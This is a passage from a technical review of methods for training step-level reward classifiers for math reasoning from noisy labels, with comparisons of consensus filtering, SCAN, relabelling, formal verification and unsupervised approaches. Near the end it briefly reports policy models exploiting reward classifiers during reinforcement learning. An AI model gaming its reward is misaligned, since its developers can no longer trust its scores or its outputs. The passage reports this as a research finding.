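The method may not suit completers that reason at length before they answer. When Wang and colleagues used one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as the strong completer, it labelled more than 98% of steps as correct because it usually noticed and repaired earlier mistakes. The two completers could therefore agree on a negative label for fewer than 2% of steps, so the filtered data would contain almost no examples of errors.

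### What agreement does to the balance of labels

Filtering can deepen the class imbalance even with ordinary annotators. Suppose that 270 of 1,000 steps are wrong. Annotators A and B each accept 40% of wrong steps, while A rejects 10% of correct steps and B rejects 5%. If their mistakes are independent within each class, the results are:

| | A alone | B alone | Where A and B agree |
|---|---|---|---|
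| Steps with a label | 1,000 | 1,000 | 768 |
| Labels that are right | 82% | 86% | 94% |
| Share of negative labels | 23.5% | 19.9% | 13.1% |
| Negative labels that are right | 69% | 82% | 96% |
| Positive labels that are wrong | 14.1% | 13.5% | 6.5% |

Nearly all the agreed negative labels are correct. But 27% of the steps are wrong, and only 13% of the agreed labels are negative. The annotators disagree more often on wrong steps, so the filter discards 48% of them (130 of 270) and only 14% of the correct steps.

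The ratio of positive to negative labels rises from 3.3 for A alone to 6.6 for the agreed labels. A classifier trained on the agreed labels would therefore be more biased towards accepting steps, although a higher threshold could undo that part of the damage.

No threshold can recover the errors that both annotators miss. Here, both label 43 wrong steps as positive. If they always missed the same 40% of wrong steps, that number would rise to 108, and 14.8% of the agreed positive labels would be wrong, slightly more than for either annotator alone. The classifier would be trained on these kinds of mistake only as examples of correct reasoning.

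In practice, filtering does not always reduce the share of negative labels. They make up 21% of *Athena*'s filtered set and 19% of the unfiltered one, though the two sets contain different solutions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. The share also falls less when annotators accept few wrong steps, or when they tend to accept the same wrong steps.

Filtering whole solutions discards more data than filtering individual steps. With A and B's error rates, both annotators accept a correct step 85.5% of the time. They would both pass an error-free four-step solution 53% of the time, but an eight-step one only 29%. They would agree on the exact position of an error at step 5 in 19% of cases. A filter like Qwen's therefore disproportionately keeps short solutions and obvious mistakes.

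In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also discard a whole solution if the two labels differ on any step. One label comes from a judge, QwQ-32B, which writes and runs code to check each step. The other is a Monte Carlo label based on how much the step changes the success rate. To reduce errors on hard problems, they use 128 rollouts per step where the completer succeeds less than 10% of the time, and as few as 32 on the easiest problems. The labels still differed often enough that the filter removed about 51% of the data, leaving 23,000 examples. GenPRM is trained to write out its checks as well as its verdicts, so its benchmark scores don't measure the effect of the filter alone.

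### Are the discarded steps worth keeping?

The discarded steps include many correct ones from hard problems. If a completer succeeds in 5% of rollouts from a correct step, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time. A good judge labels the step correct, so the two labels conflict and the filter drops it. This almost never happens on an easy problem where the success rate is 90%. Xie and colleagues avoid the loss by correcting suspect labels instead of discarding them.

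*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful disputed steps are in a biology task, predicting how switching off one gene affects the activity of another. Each step received labels from a Qwen3-32B judge under three prompts and from rollouts by several smaller Qwen3 models. A majority vote set the final label.

They measured agreement as 1 minus the variance of the labels, which gives 1 for a unanimous vote and 0.75 for an even split. They also averaged this over the 20 most similar steps in the dataset, assuming that a label is more trustworthy if the annotators also agree on similar steps. The two measures divide the steps into four groups, and they trained classifiers on different combinations of these groups.

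A classifier trained only on steps with high agreement on both measures, which made up 62% of the labels, reached an F1 of about 64 on a cell type absent from the training data. Training on all the labels gave 64.0, so the other 38% added almost nothing overall. Adding only the disputed steps whose neighbours had high agreement improved the result, although a classifier trained on those steps alone performed poorly.

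Even steps with low agreement on both measures sometimes helped. Chan and colleagues suggest that some of these steps are hard examples rather than mislabeled ones. Their F1 score is calculated on the final answers chosen by Best-of-8, so it measures how well the classifier judged steps only indirectly. They also had no expert step labels to check the filtered labels against.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* discards the easy examples. Its system, ActPRM, gives one classifier many output layers and measures how much their scores differ. It keeps a solution if the scores differ noticeably, or their average does not indicate a confident prediction, at any step up to the first predicted error. QwQ-32B then labels the retained solutions without a second annotator.

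In a trial with 100,000 solutions, selecting uncertain ones gave an F1 3.3 points higher than random selection when each used half the labelling budget. In a larger trial, selecting 256,000 solutions this way also gave better results than choosing 256,000 at random.

Selecting solutions by the classifier's uncertainty is compatible with consensus filtering, because disagreement between annotators suggests that a label may be wrong, while uncertainty in the classifier suggests that it can learn from the example. A developer could select uncertain solutions and then filter their labels by agreement, but a strict filter would probably discard many of them.

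### How much of the gain is distillation?

Ding and colleagues object that filtering with a 72-billion-parameter judge brings in outside knowledge. They attribute much of the benefit to distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's verdicts, and therefore keep such classifiers separate from those trained on Monte Carlo labels alone. Their own best classifier, trained without a large judge, has an F1 of 59.1, compared with 73.5 for Qwen's. Qwen's classifier also had more than seven times as much training data, so the gap does not measure the effect of distillation.

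Qwen's filter doesn't change any labels and keeps only those that the judge also gave, so the judge provides the labels and the rollouts only determine which ones to keep. A fair test would compare the judge's labels on the agreed solutions with its labels on an equally large random sample of solutions. Neither Qwen's smaller test nor its larger one includes this comparison.

The available results point both ways:

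| Classifier | Judge | Judge's F1 | How solutions were selected | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, judge labels only | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | No selection | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | Agreement with rollouts | 73.5 |
| ActPRM, 100,000 solutions | QwQ-32B | 81.6 | No selection | about 67 |
| ActPRM, final version | QwQ-32B | 81.6 | Classifier's uncertainty | 75.0 |

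The released Qwen classifier scores 12 points higher than its own judge, which is hard to explain if it only learned to copy the judge's verdicts. The rollouts add information that the judge lacks at test time, because they depend on the known answer to each problem. The judge is more likely to be right when the rollouts agree with it. Agreement has the same effect in *Athena*'s label test, even though the second model is much weaker than the first and unlikely to know more. The strong completer is right on 83.4% of all steps, but on 94.1% of those where the weaker model agrees with it.

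The ActPRM results show how much the judge matters. With no consensus filter, a classifier trained on 100,000 solutions labelled by QwQ-32B had an F1 about 20 points higher than one trained on 860,000 labelled by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Both classifiers started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct but were trained on different problems. The final version of ActPRM slightly outscores Qwen's filtered classifier on ProcessBench and ties with it on PRMBench, at 65.5. A good enough judge can therefore make up for the lack of a filter, but nobody appears to have tested whether a filter would further improve QwQ-32B's labels.

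By the study's estimate, ActPRM's labels also took about 6% as many generated tokens as Qwen's. Most of Qwen's tokens went to sampling rollouts at every step. Qwen's training data are not public, so the estimate uses the typical length of ActPRM's solutions.

Distillation is fine if the aim is only to build a good classifier. But it matters to anyone who has no stronger model to use as a judge, or who wants to know whether a second annotator is worth adding. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026), a survey, still cites the Qwen study for the claim that consensus filtering can make automatic labels more reliable.

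### Averaging votes and using larger panels

Developers can also combine several verdicts without discarding anything. In *AURORA*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) prompt one strong judge in several ways, such as with different worked examples or an instruction to read the question again. They sample several verdicts for each prompt, take the most common one, and then average across prompts, so a step that passes under three of four prompts gets a soft label of 0.75. The judge also sees the reference answer.

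The resulting classifier has an F1 of 74.3, slightly above Qwen's filtered one. The two also differ in their solutions and labelling prompts, so the higher score doesn't show that averaging is better than filtering. Varying the prompt can reduce mistakes that depend on its wording, but a judge that can't detect a misapplied theorem will probably miss the error under every prompt.

Chan and colleagues mixed judge labels with rollouts from several models and got an average F1 of 68.5 across four cell types, compared with 66.9 for the judge with a single prompt. All their annotators were Qwen3 models, which may make the same mistakes more often than models from different developers would.

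Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, studied panels of models from different developers, though for final answers and not for step labels. Each model solves a problem once, and the panel chooses the most common answer. Liu also gives a formula for the probability that all M models agree on the same wrong answer, an error that no agreement filter can detect:

$$\text{floor} = s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

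Here a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the probability that a model gives the most common wrong answer when it is wrong. In Liu's tests, the measured floor was zero on AIME problems and 0.4% on MATH-500, but 3.0% on graduate-level science questions and 14.3% on a broad test with ten options per question. Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so models seldom make the same mistake by chance.

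Labels for individual steps lack this protection. A step can only be labeled correct or wrong, so annotators who mislabel it always agree, and s is 1. Suppose three annotators each mislabel 20% of steps. If their errors are independent, all three mislabel 0.8% of steps, and 1.5% of their unanimous labels are mistaken. With an error correlation of 0.25, these figures rise to 4.2% and 6.5%.

Requiring agreement on the position of the first error, as Qwen's filter does, restores some of the protection against rejecting correct steps, because two annotators that both make this mistake will often reject different steps. It does little against missed errors, because annotators that overlook an error agree that the solution has none, and the flawed solution stays in the training data as an example of correct work.

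## Can a classifier learn from noisy labels without discarding them?

A classifier can learn from noisy labels to some extent without discarding them. Classifiers trained with two methods that soften or rewrite doubtful Monte Carlo labels match the ProcessBench F1 of one trained on human labels. They find more errors, but they also reject far more error-free solutions, especially on hard problems.

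### How a loss can allow for wrong labels

If we know how often an annotator makes each kind of mistake, we can build those rates into the training loss. Let a be the share of wrong steps that get a positive label, and b the share of correct steps that get a negative one. If the classifier gives a step the score r, the probability that its label is positive is:

$$q = (1-b)\,r + a\,(1-r)$$

Training then applies cross-entropy to q instead of r. The quantity q has to match the noisy labels, which leaves r free to estimate whether the step is really correct. If a share p̃ of the labels in a group of similar steps is positive, the loss is lowest at q = p̃, which gives:

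$$r = \frac{\tilde p-a}{1-a-b}$$

In the invented dataset of 1,000 steps, the lenient labelling rule gives positive labels to 57 of the 100 wrong steps and negative labels to 17 of the 900 correct ones, so a is 0.57 and b is 0.02. A classifier trained with plain cross-entropy scores the wrong steps 0.57 and accepts them all. With the corrected loss, it scores the wrong steps 0, the hard correct steps (83% of which have positive labels) 0.64, and the easy correct steps 1.

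A threshold of 0.78 on the uncorrected scores would give the same verdicts. When a and b are constant, r increases with p̃, so the correction changes the scores but not their order. In the ideal case, it makes the classifier stricter, as a class weight does, but no better at distinguishing correct steps from incorrect ones.

Another version of the correction changes the loss on each label so that its average over the label noise equals the loss on the true label. If ℓ₁ is the usual loss for a positive label and ℓ₀ the usual loss for a negative one, a negative label then costs:

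$$\tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-b)\,\ell_0 - a\,\ell_1}{1-a-b}$$

With the rates above, this is 2.4ℓ₀ − 1.4ℓ₁. Negative labels count for more because the lenient rule rarely gives one by mistake. But ℓ₁ is subtracted and grows without limit as r approaches 0, so a large network can push the loss towards minus infinity by memorising the negative labels.

### Why step labels have no fixed error rates

Both corrections assume that every wrong step has the same chance of a positive label, and every correct step the same chance of a negative one. Monte Carlo labels don't behave this way, because the chance depends on how often the completer succeeds from that particular step. With eight rollouts and the lenient rule:

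| Step | Success rate per rollout | Chance of a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, easy problem | 0.90 | 100% |
| Correct, hard problem | 0.20 | 83% |
| Correct, very hard problem | 0.05 | 34% |
| Wrong, rarely repaired | 0.01 | 8% |
| Wrong, sometimes repaired | 0.10 | 57% |
| Wrong, often repaired | 0.30 | 94% |

A wrong step that the completer often repairs is much more likely to get a positive label than a correct step on a very hard problem. A correction that assumes constant noise rates preserves this order, so it still ranks the wrong step above the correct one. A useful correction needs information about the individual question, step or rollout.

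### How SCAN softens doubtful labels

Ding and colleagues use the completer's success rate on the whole problem as that information. Their method, SCAN, starts with 7,500 problems from the MATH training set. The completer, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem, and its success rate, S, is the share with the right answer. It then runs eight rollouts per step on the failed solutions, but only for problems where S is above a minimum.

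The label of step t depends on its distance from the first step at which every rollout fails, which the method records as the error at position e:

$$\hat y_t = \begin{cases}\min\left(\hat c_t / S,\; 1\right) & \text{if } e-t \le d\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } e-t > d\end{cases}$$

Here ĉ_t is the share of successful rollouts from step t, and d is 2. Only the recorded error and the two steps before it get a soft label. Ding and colleagues chose this window because a real error often lies just before the recorded one.

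Suppose the completer solves the algebra problem from the first section in 75% of attempts, and its rollouts first all fail at step 6, although the real mistake is at step 5:

| Step | Successful rollouts | Ordinary hard label | SCAN label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 6 or 7 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 of 8 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 5 (the real error) | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The real error no longer counts as a correct step. Dividing by S, the completer's success rate on the question, matters more on hard questions. If the completer solves a question in only 25% of attempts and succeeds in two of eight rollouts from a correct step, the ordinary soft label is 0.25, while the SCAN label is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1.

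The method can underrate correct steps. Step 4 is correct, but an unlucky sample of rollouts lowers its label to 0.83. Labels are capped at 1, so lucky samples cannot make up for unlucky ones. If a correct step leaves the success rate at exactly 50%, its SCAN label averages 0.86 with eight rollouts. A correct step that begins a difficult route to the answer also gets a label below 1, because the completer succeeds less often from there than from the start.

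### SCAN's gains and its false rejections

Ding and colleagues trained one classifier on 101,000 solutions (SCAN-Base) and another on 197,000 (SCAN-Pro). The larger set adds solutions from two other completers, and dividing by each completer's own success rate makes their labels more comparable. Producing all the data took 374.5 GPU hours. The table compares these classifiers with one that Zhang and colleagues trained from the same base model on PRM800K's human labels. Each cell shows the percentage of first errors found, then the percentage of error-free solutions passed.

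| Test set | SCAN-Base | SCAN-Pro | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.1 / 81.9 | 72.9 / 90.7 | 53.1 / 95.3 |
| MATH | 55.6 / 69.5 | 58.6 / 73.6 | 48.0 / 90.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.9 / 45.4 | 44.2 / 47.8 | 35.7 / 87.3 |
| Omni-MATH | 41.6 / 52.7 | 37.8 / 53.1 | 29.8 / 86.3 |
| Mean F1 | 56.8 | 59.1 | 56.5 |

SCAN-Pro's lead in mean F1 comes from the two easier sets. On OlympiadBench, its F1 is 45.9, compared with 50.7 for the classifier trained on human labels. SCAN-Pro finds a larger share of the errors there, by 8.5 percentage points, but passes a smaller share of the error-free solutions, by 39.5 points. If each solution had seven steps and the classifier's mistakes were independent, SCAN-Pro's pass rate of 47.8% would mean that it rejects about 10% of correct steps, compared with 2% for the classifier trained on human labels.

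The study's abstract reports a rise in F1 from 19.9 to 59.1. The lower score is for the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, prompted as a judge without any training on step labels. The rise therefore includes the full gain from training on step labels, not just the effect of handling noise.

A fairer baseline is the classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained from the same base model on 860,000 solutions with uncorrected Monte Carlo labels. On OlympiadBench, it passes 41.3% of error-free solutions and finds 12.7% of the errors, while SCAN-Pro passes slightly more and finds 44.2%. On the other three sets, the pass rates are within two points of each other, and SCAN-Pro finds a share of errors at least ten points higher. A stricter threshold couldn't produce this difference, so SCAN-Pro seems better at locating errors. However, the two training sets also contain different problems and solutions,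 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

In Ding and colleagues' ablations, which all use the same data, both the soft labels near the error and the division by S improved the classifier. It soon overfitted with hard labels everywhere (d = 0), and it also did worse with soft labels everywhere than with d = 2. Estimating S from 128 solutions per question instead of 64 helped too, with the training set size fixed at 30,000.

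Choosing suitable questions probably accounts for much of the reduction in noise. On ProcessBench, the share of solutions with a misplaced or missed error fell from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Leaving out questions that the completer rarely solves removes many misplaced errors, whereas if the rollouts first fail at step 6, softening the label on step 5 doesn't change that.

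That choice may also explain the false rejections on Olympiad problems. SCAN-Base never trains on correct reasoning about questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can't solve, so it may classify difficult reasoning as wrong. In a sample of 60 ProcessBench errors, the classifier located calculation errors more often (15 of 20) than logical errors (9 of 20) or conceptual ones (10 of 20).

### Cancelling rollouts that repair the step

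Xie and colleagues build their training labels with the correction they tested on PRM800K. They count a successful rollout as a failure if a judge model finds that the rollout repaired the step.

Using a judge to cancel successes in which the completer repaired a wrong step can reduce false acceptances while adding few false rejections of correct steps. Suppose the completer repairs a wrong step in 10% of rollouts and the judge catches 80% of the repairs. The step's effective success rate falls from 10% to 2%, and its chance of a positive label falls from 57% to 15%. If the judge also wrongly cancels 10% of the successes from a correct step on a hard problem, that step's success rate falls from 20% to 18%, and its chance of a negative label rises only from 17% to 20%. These figures assume that the judge's mistakes on different rollouts are independent, but in practice it may misread the same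 step every time.

The judge is prompted to assess directly whether the step is correct, so some of the benefit could come from its own mathematical ability. But that ability is limited. Xie and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, and Ding and colleagues list its mean ProcessBench F1 as only 36.8. The judge's task is easier here than on the benchmark because the rollout contains the correct solution.

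### Relabelling with the classifier's own scores

Cancelling successes can't help a correct step whose rollouts all fail. For these steps, Xie and colleagues let the classifier revise its own training labels. They first train it on the judge-corrected hard labels and then score every training step. Where the score r differs from the current label y by more than a tolerance δ, the score replaces the label:

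$$y_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r-y| > \delta\\ y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They retrain on the revised labels and repeat the process, lowering δ from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1. A correct step mislabeled 0 with a score of 0.9 would be relabeled 0.9 in the first round.

Xie and colleagues tested each stage with 128,000 solutions (about a million steps) and the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each cell again shows errors found, then error-free solutions passed:

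| Test set | Plain Monte Carlo labels | With repaired rollouts cancelled | With relabelling as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.2 / 92.7 | 55.6 / 94.5 | 65.5 / 95.1 |
| MATH | 21.5 / 77.8 | 41.9 / 78.5 | 55.2 / 79.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 12.6 / 60.1 | 22.5 / 61.2 | 35.8 / 60.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 12.9 / 54.6 | 20.8 / 55.7 | 32.9 / 61.9 |
| Mean F1 | 30.4 | 44.3 | 57.4 |

The accuracies in the middle column imply a mean F1 of about 47, so the first stage may have contributed somewhat more of the gain than the published averages suggest.

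These results are the clearest sign in this line of work that handling noise can help a classifier tell correct steps from incorrect ones. The three classifiers use the same problems, solutions and base model. At both stages, the classifier finds more errors in every set, while the share of error-free solutions it passes stays level or rises, whereas that share would have fallen if the classifier had only become stricter.

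Relabelling also adds three rounds of training, and the comparison doesn't include a classifier trained equally long on unchanged labels. Extra training alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, since Ding and colleagues found that several passes over synthetic labels led to rapid overfitting.

The classifier trained on plain labels gave a score of 0.89 to a step falsely claiming that 481 is prime. That score fell to 0.43 after the first stage and 0.36 after the second. The score for a step that correctly converted a base-3 number rose from 0.40 to 0.91 after the first stage and was 0.89 after the second. The first stage can only change positive labels to negative, so the correct step's higher score must be an indirect effect of training on a cleaner set, or chance.

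The benefit was less clear for a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter classifier. Over the two stages, its mean F1 rose from 26.0 to 32.4 and then to 39.0, but the share of error-free GSM8K solutions it passed fell from 89.3% to 77.3%. Part of its improvement therefore came from stricter scoring. On OlympiadBench, relabelling lowered both accuracies slightly.

The gains were also smaller for choosing answers than for finding errors. With eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the 7-billion-parameter classifier's Best-of-8 accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then to 75.9%. Taking the most common answer, without a classifier, gave 75.8%.

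### When self-correction confirms the majority

A classifier that rewrites its own labels can turn a bias towards positive steps into a near certainty. Consider a group of steps that the classifier cannot tell apart, of which 88% are correct and 12% wrong, with no labelling mistakes. The ideal score for every step in the group is 0.88. If labels are replaced when they differ from the score by more than δ = 0.3, the positive labels stay at 1, because they differ by only 0.12. The negative labels differ by 0.88, so they change to 0.88.

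The average label in the group rises from 0.88 to 0.99, and the next round of training raises the scores to match. The procedure has erased every correct negative label in the group because it can't distinguish a labelling mistake from an error that the classifier hasn't learned to recognise.

The same mechanism helps when the majority label is right. In the invented dataset, the hard correct steps score 0.83. Replacing their 17 mistaken negative labels with 0.83 raises the group's average label to 0.97. The wrong steps score 0.57, which differs from both 0 and 1 by more than 0.3, so all their labels change to 0.57 and their average does not change. Self-correction widens the gap between the two groups here, but a threshold of 0.5 still accepts the wrong steps.

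Xie and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that few wrong labels remain after the first stage, so a strong disagreement probably means the label is wrong. Their check on PRM800K doesn't support this, because only 69.3% of the corrected labels agreed with the human ones when they used the same completer and judge as in training. Their larger classifier still found more errors after relabelling, so it didn't simply drift towards accepting every step.

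*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a less encouraging test of self-labelling. The study trained a classifier on a fifth of PRM800K and used its confident predictions as labels for further solutions. Average Best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 69.1% with the human labels alone to 66.1% with the added labels. For four of the six models that wrote the solutions, accuracy was within 0.2 points of that from picking a solution at random, as if the classifier gave nearly all of them the same score. However, self-labelling improved guided search in most settings.

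A developer can watch for this failure by tracking the share of negative labels across rounds. A small set of human labels that the procedure never rewrites would show whether the labels that disappeared were mistakes.

### Steadier estimates from the same rollouts

Another approach is to make the labels less noisy in the first place. ComMCS, the method by which Sun and colleagues reduce the variance of soft labels, relies on the fact that a step's chance of success is the average, over all the steps that could follow it, of the chance of success from there. The estimate for the next step is therefore also an unbiased, though noisier, estimate for the current one, and the two can be averaged with weights w and 1 − w:

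$$\hat c = w\,\hat c_t + (1-w)\,\hat c_{t+1}$$

Suppose a step's true chance of success is 0.5, so an estimate from eight rollouts has a variance of 0.031. If the chance of success across possible next steps has a standard deviation of 0.33, the next step's estimate has a variance of 0.125. Giving the current step's estimate a weight of w = 0.8 and the next step's a weight of 0.2 produces a combined variance of 0.64 × 0.031 + 0.04 × 0.125, or 0.025, the same as an estimate from ten rollouts.

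The average is unbiased only if the next step is a random draw from the completer. It would be biased in a dataset that keeps only failed solutions, because their next steps are worse than average.

Combining the estimates can also make it harder to tell where an error occurs. In the SCAN example, step 4 is correct and five of its eight rollouts succeed, while step 5 is wrong and only one of its eight succeeds. With w = 0.8, the label of step 4 falls from 0.63 to 0.53 because of the mistake in step 5. This is harmless on average for a model that predicts success, but it can cause a model that has to locate the first error to put it at the wrong step.

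### Exact labels from formal verification

Software can label steps without sampling if the solution is in a formal language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* does this with a system called FOVER. Language models write formal solutions to logic puzzles and grade-school math problems. The solver Z3 checks each step of the logic solutions, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks each step of the math solutions.

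Isabelle normally stops at the first mistake, which would leave the later steps without labels. FOVER avoids this by checking each step separately, replacing the justifications of all the other steps with a placeholder that Isabelle accepts without proof. A step that follows correctly from a false earlier result therefore gets a positive label.

The resulting dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Each example ends at its labeled step, and training computes the loss only on that step. This gives exact control over the class balance, which is hard when one pass over a solution trains on all its steps.

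The classifiers train on formal text but still improve on ordinary mathematical writing. On ProcessBench, using the steps up to the first error, training raised mean AUROC from 67.4 to 77.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9 to 85.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so both models ranked steps better. These gains are measured against the same models before training, so they don't show how FOVER's labels compare with Monte Carlo or human ones. Average Best-of-7 accuracy on mathematics rose by 1.7 points for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen.

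Training on exact labels can also make a classifier too strict for informal work. One solution correctly narrows x to a range and rounds the upper limit from 5.444… to 5.44. The untrained Llama model scored this step 1.00, and the FOVER version scored it 0.68. Rounding is a mistake in a formal proof, but it makes no difference here because the answer must be an integer.

### Training without step labels

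*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses neither step labels nor known answers. It relies on the probabilities that an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigns to a plus or minus sign placed after each step. To test whether the first error is at step j, the method puts a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step j, then adds up the log-probabilities of those signs:

$$S(j) = \ln p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \ln p_t^+$$

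Suppose the model predicts a plus sign after each of a solution's three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.50, and the probability of no error is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.22. Step 3 is the most plausible place for the first error.

The method scores about 13 solutions together, so that each solution and its proposed signs serve as an example for the next. Reinforcement learning then trains a classifier to propose error positions with a high joint score. In early experiments, useless answers sometimes scored highest, such as marking every solution error-free or marking the first step of every solution as wrong, because a repeated pattern makes the next sign easy to predict. The method therefore includes a penalty that applies when these two verdicts make up more than about 75% of a batch.

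The trained classifier did better than the same language model scoring one solution at a time. Each cell shows errors found, then error-free solutions passed:

| Test set | Language model alone | Unsupervised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37 / 75 | 44 / 89 |
| MATH | 33 / 61 | 41 / 72 |
| OlympiadBench | 22 / 46 | 35 / 55 |
| Omni-MATH | 19 / 44 | 34 / 48 |

Both accuracies improved in every set, so a change in strictness alone does not explain the gains. Mean F1 rose from 37 to 48, still well below the figure for human labels.

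The unsupervised classifier did have an advantage as a source of reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning broke down in fewer than 50 iterations when the reward came from a classifier trained on human labels for the same solutions. With the unsupervised classifier, training ran to the end without signs that the model was exploiting the reward. Qwen2.5-7B, however, eventually exploited both classifiers.

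### Mixing step labels with final answers

Final answers are cheap to check, but they say little about individual steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* connects the two by predicting how each step changes the state of a solution. At every step the classifier estimates a break probability α, that sound reasoning becomes unsound, and a repair probability β, that unsound reasoning becomes sound again. If p_t is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then:

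$$p_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,p_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(1-p_{t-1})$$

Step labels train p_t directly where they exist. For solutions without them, the final answer trains the last value, and the error propagates back through the equation to the earlier steps.

The equation has the same form as the noise correction at the start of this section. The final answer is a noisy label for an early step because later steps can repair a mistake, making the label falsely positive, or introduce one, making it falsely negative. Here, the classifier estimates these error rates from the later steps of each solution instead of assuming they are constant.

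The signal weakens with distance from the final step. If every later step has a break probability of 3% and a repair probability of 1%, a change in p_t shifts the final value ten steps later by 0.96¹⁰, or about two-thirds, of that change.

Solutions that reach the right answer despite an uncorrected error can still train the classifier to predict a repair that never happened. The study reduced this risk by using answer labels from a dataset whose developers had filtered the solutions with a judge model.

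The main classifier used a fifth of PRM800K and three answer-labelled solutions for each step-labelled one. It started from Qwen3-4B, a newer model than those in the other studies. The mean F1 on ProcessBench was:

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Step labels and final answers | 65.8 |
| The same, with no repair probability | 64.5 |
| The same, with no error signal from the answer to earlier steps | 61.8 |
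| Step labels only | 58.3 |
| Final answers only | 56.2 |

Adding final answers to the step labels raised F1 by 7.5 points, and more than half of that gain depended on passing the signal back to earlier steps. It is unclear from F1 alone whether the classifier found more errors or accepted more error-free solutions.

### Errors found against solutions passed

The next table averages the two ProcessBench accuracies over the four test sets, for the classifiers with both figures:

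| Training labels | Errors found | Error-free solutions passed | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, uncorrected (Zhang and colleagues) | 31% | 65% | 40.1 |
| Monte Carlo, uncorrected (Xie and colleagues) | 20% | 71% | 30.4 |
| SCAN-Pro | 53% | 66% | 59.1 |
| Repaired rollouts cancelled, then relabelled | 47% | 74% | 57.4 |
| Unsupervised | 39% | 66% | 48 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 42% | 90% | 56.5 |

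Despite equal F1 scores, SCAN-Pro wrongly rejects 34% of error-free solutions and Xie and colleagues' final classifier 26%, compared with 10% for the classifier trained on human labels. A search on hard problems would therefore discard much more correct work with either noise-tolerant classifier than with the one trained on human labels. The filtered Qwen classifier, with an F1 of 73.5, beats both noise-tolerant classifiers on both measures, although it had far more data and a 72-billion-parameter judge.

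Part of the reason is that both methods address false acceptances more directly than false rejections. SCAN lowers the labels of steps just before a recorded error, and Xie and colleagues' judge can only cancel successes. If all eight rollouts from a correct step fail, SCAN still labels the step 0, and its only protection is to avoid questions where this is likely. Relabelling can correct that label only if the classifier already classifies the step as correct.

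Noise-tolerant labels can also be used with a consensus filter. Ding and colleagues added verdicts from QwQ-32B to 100,000 Monte Carlo-labelled solutions and kept those where the two sources agreed. Mean F1 was 52.5 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels and 60.8 with SCAN's noise-tolerant labels, so the correction still helped when combined with a strong judge.
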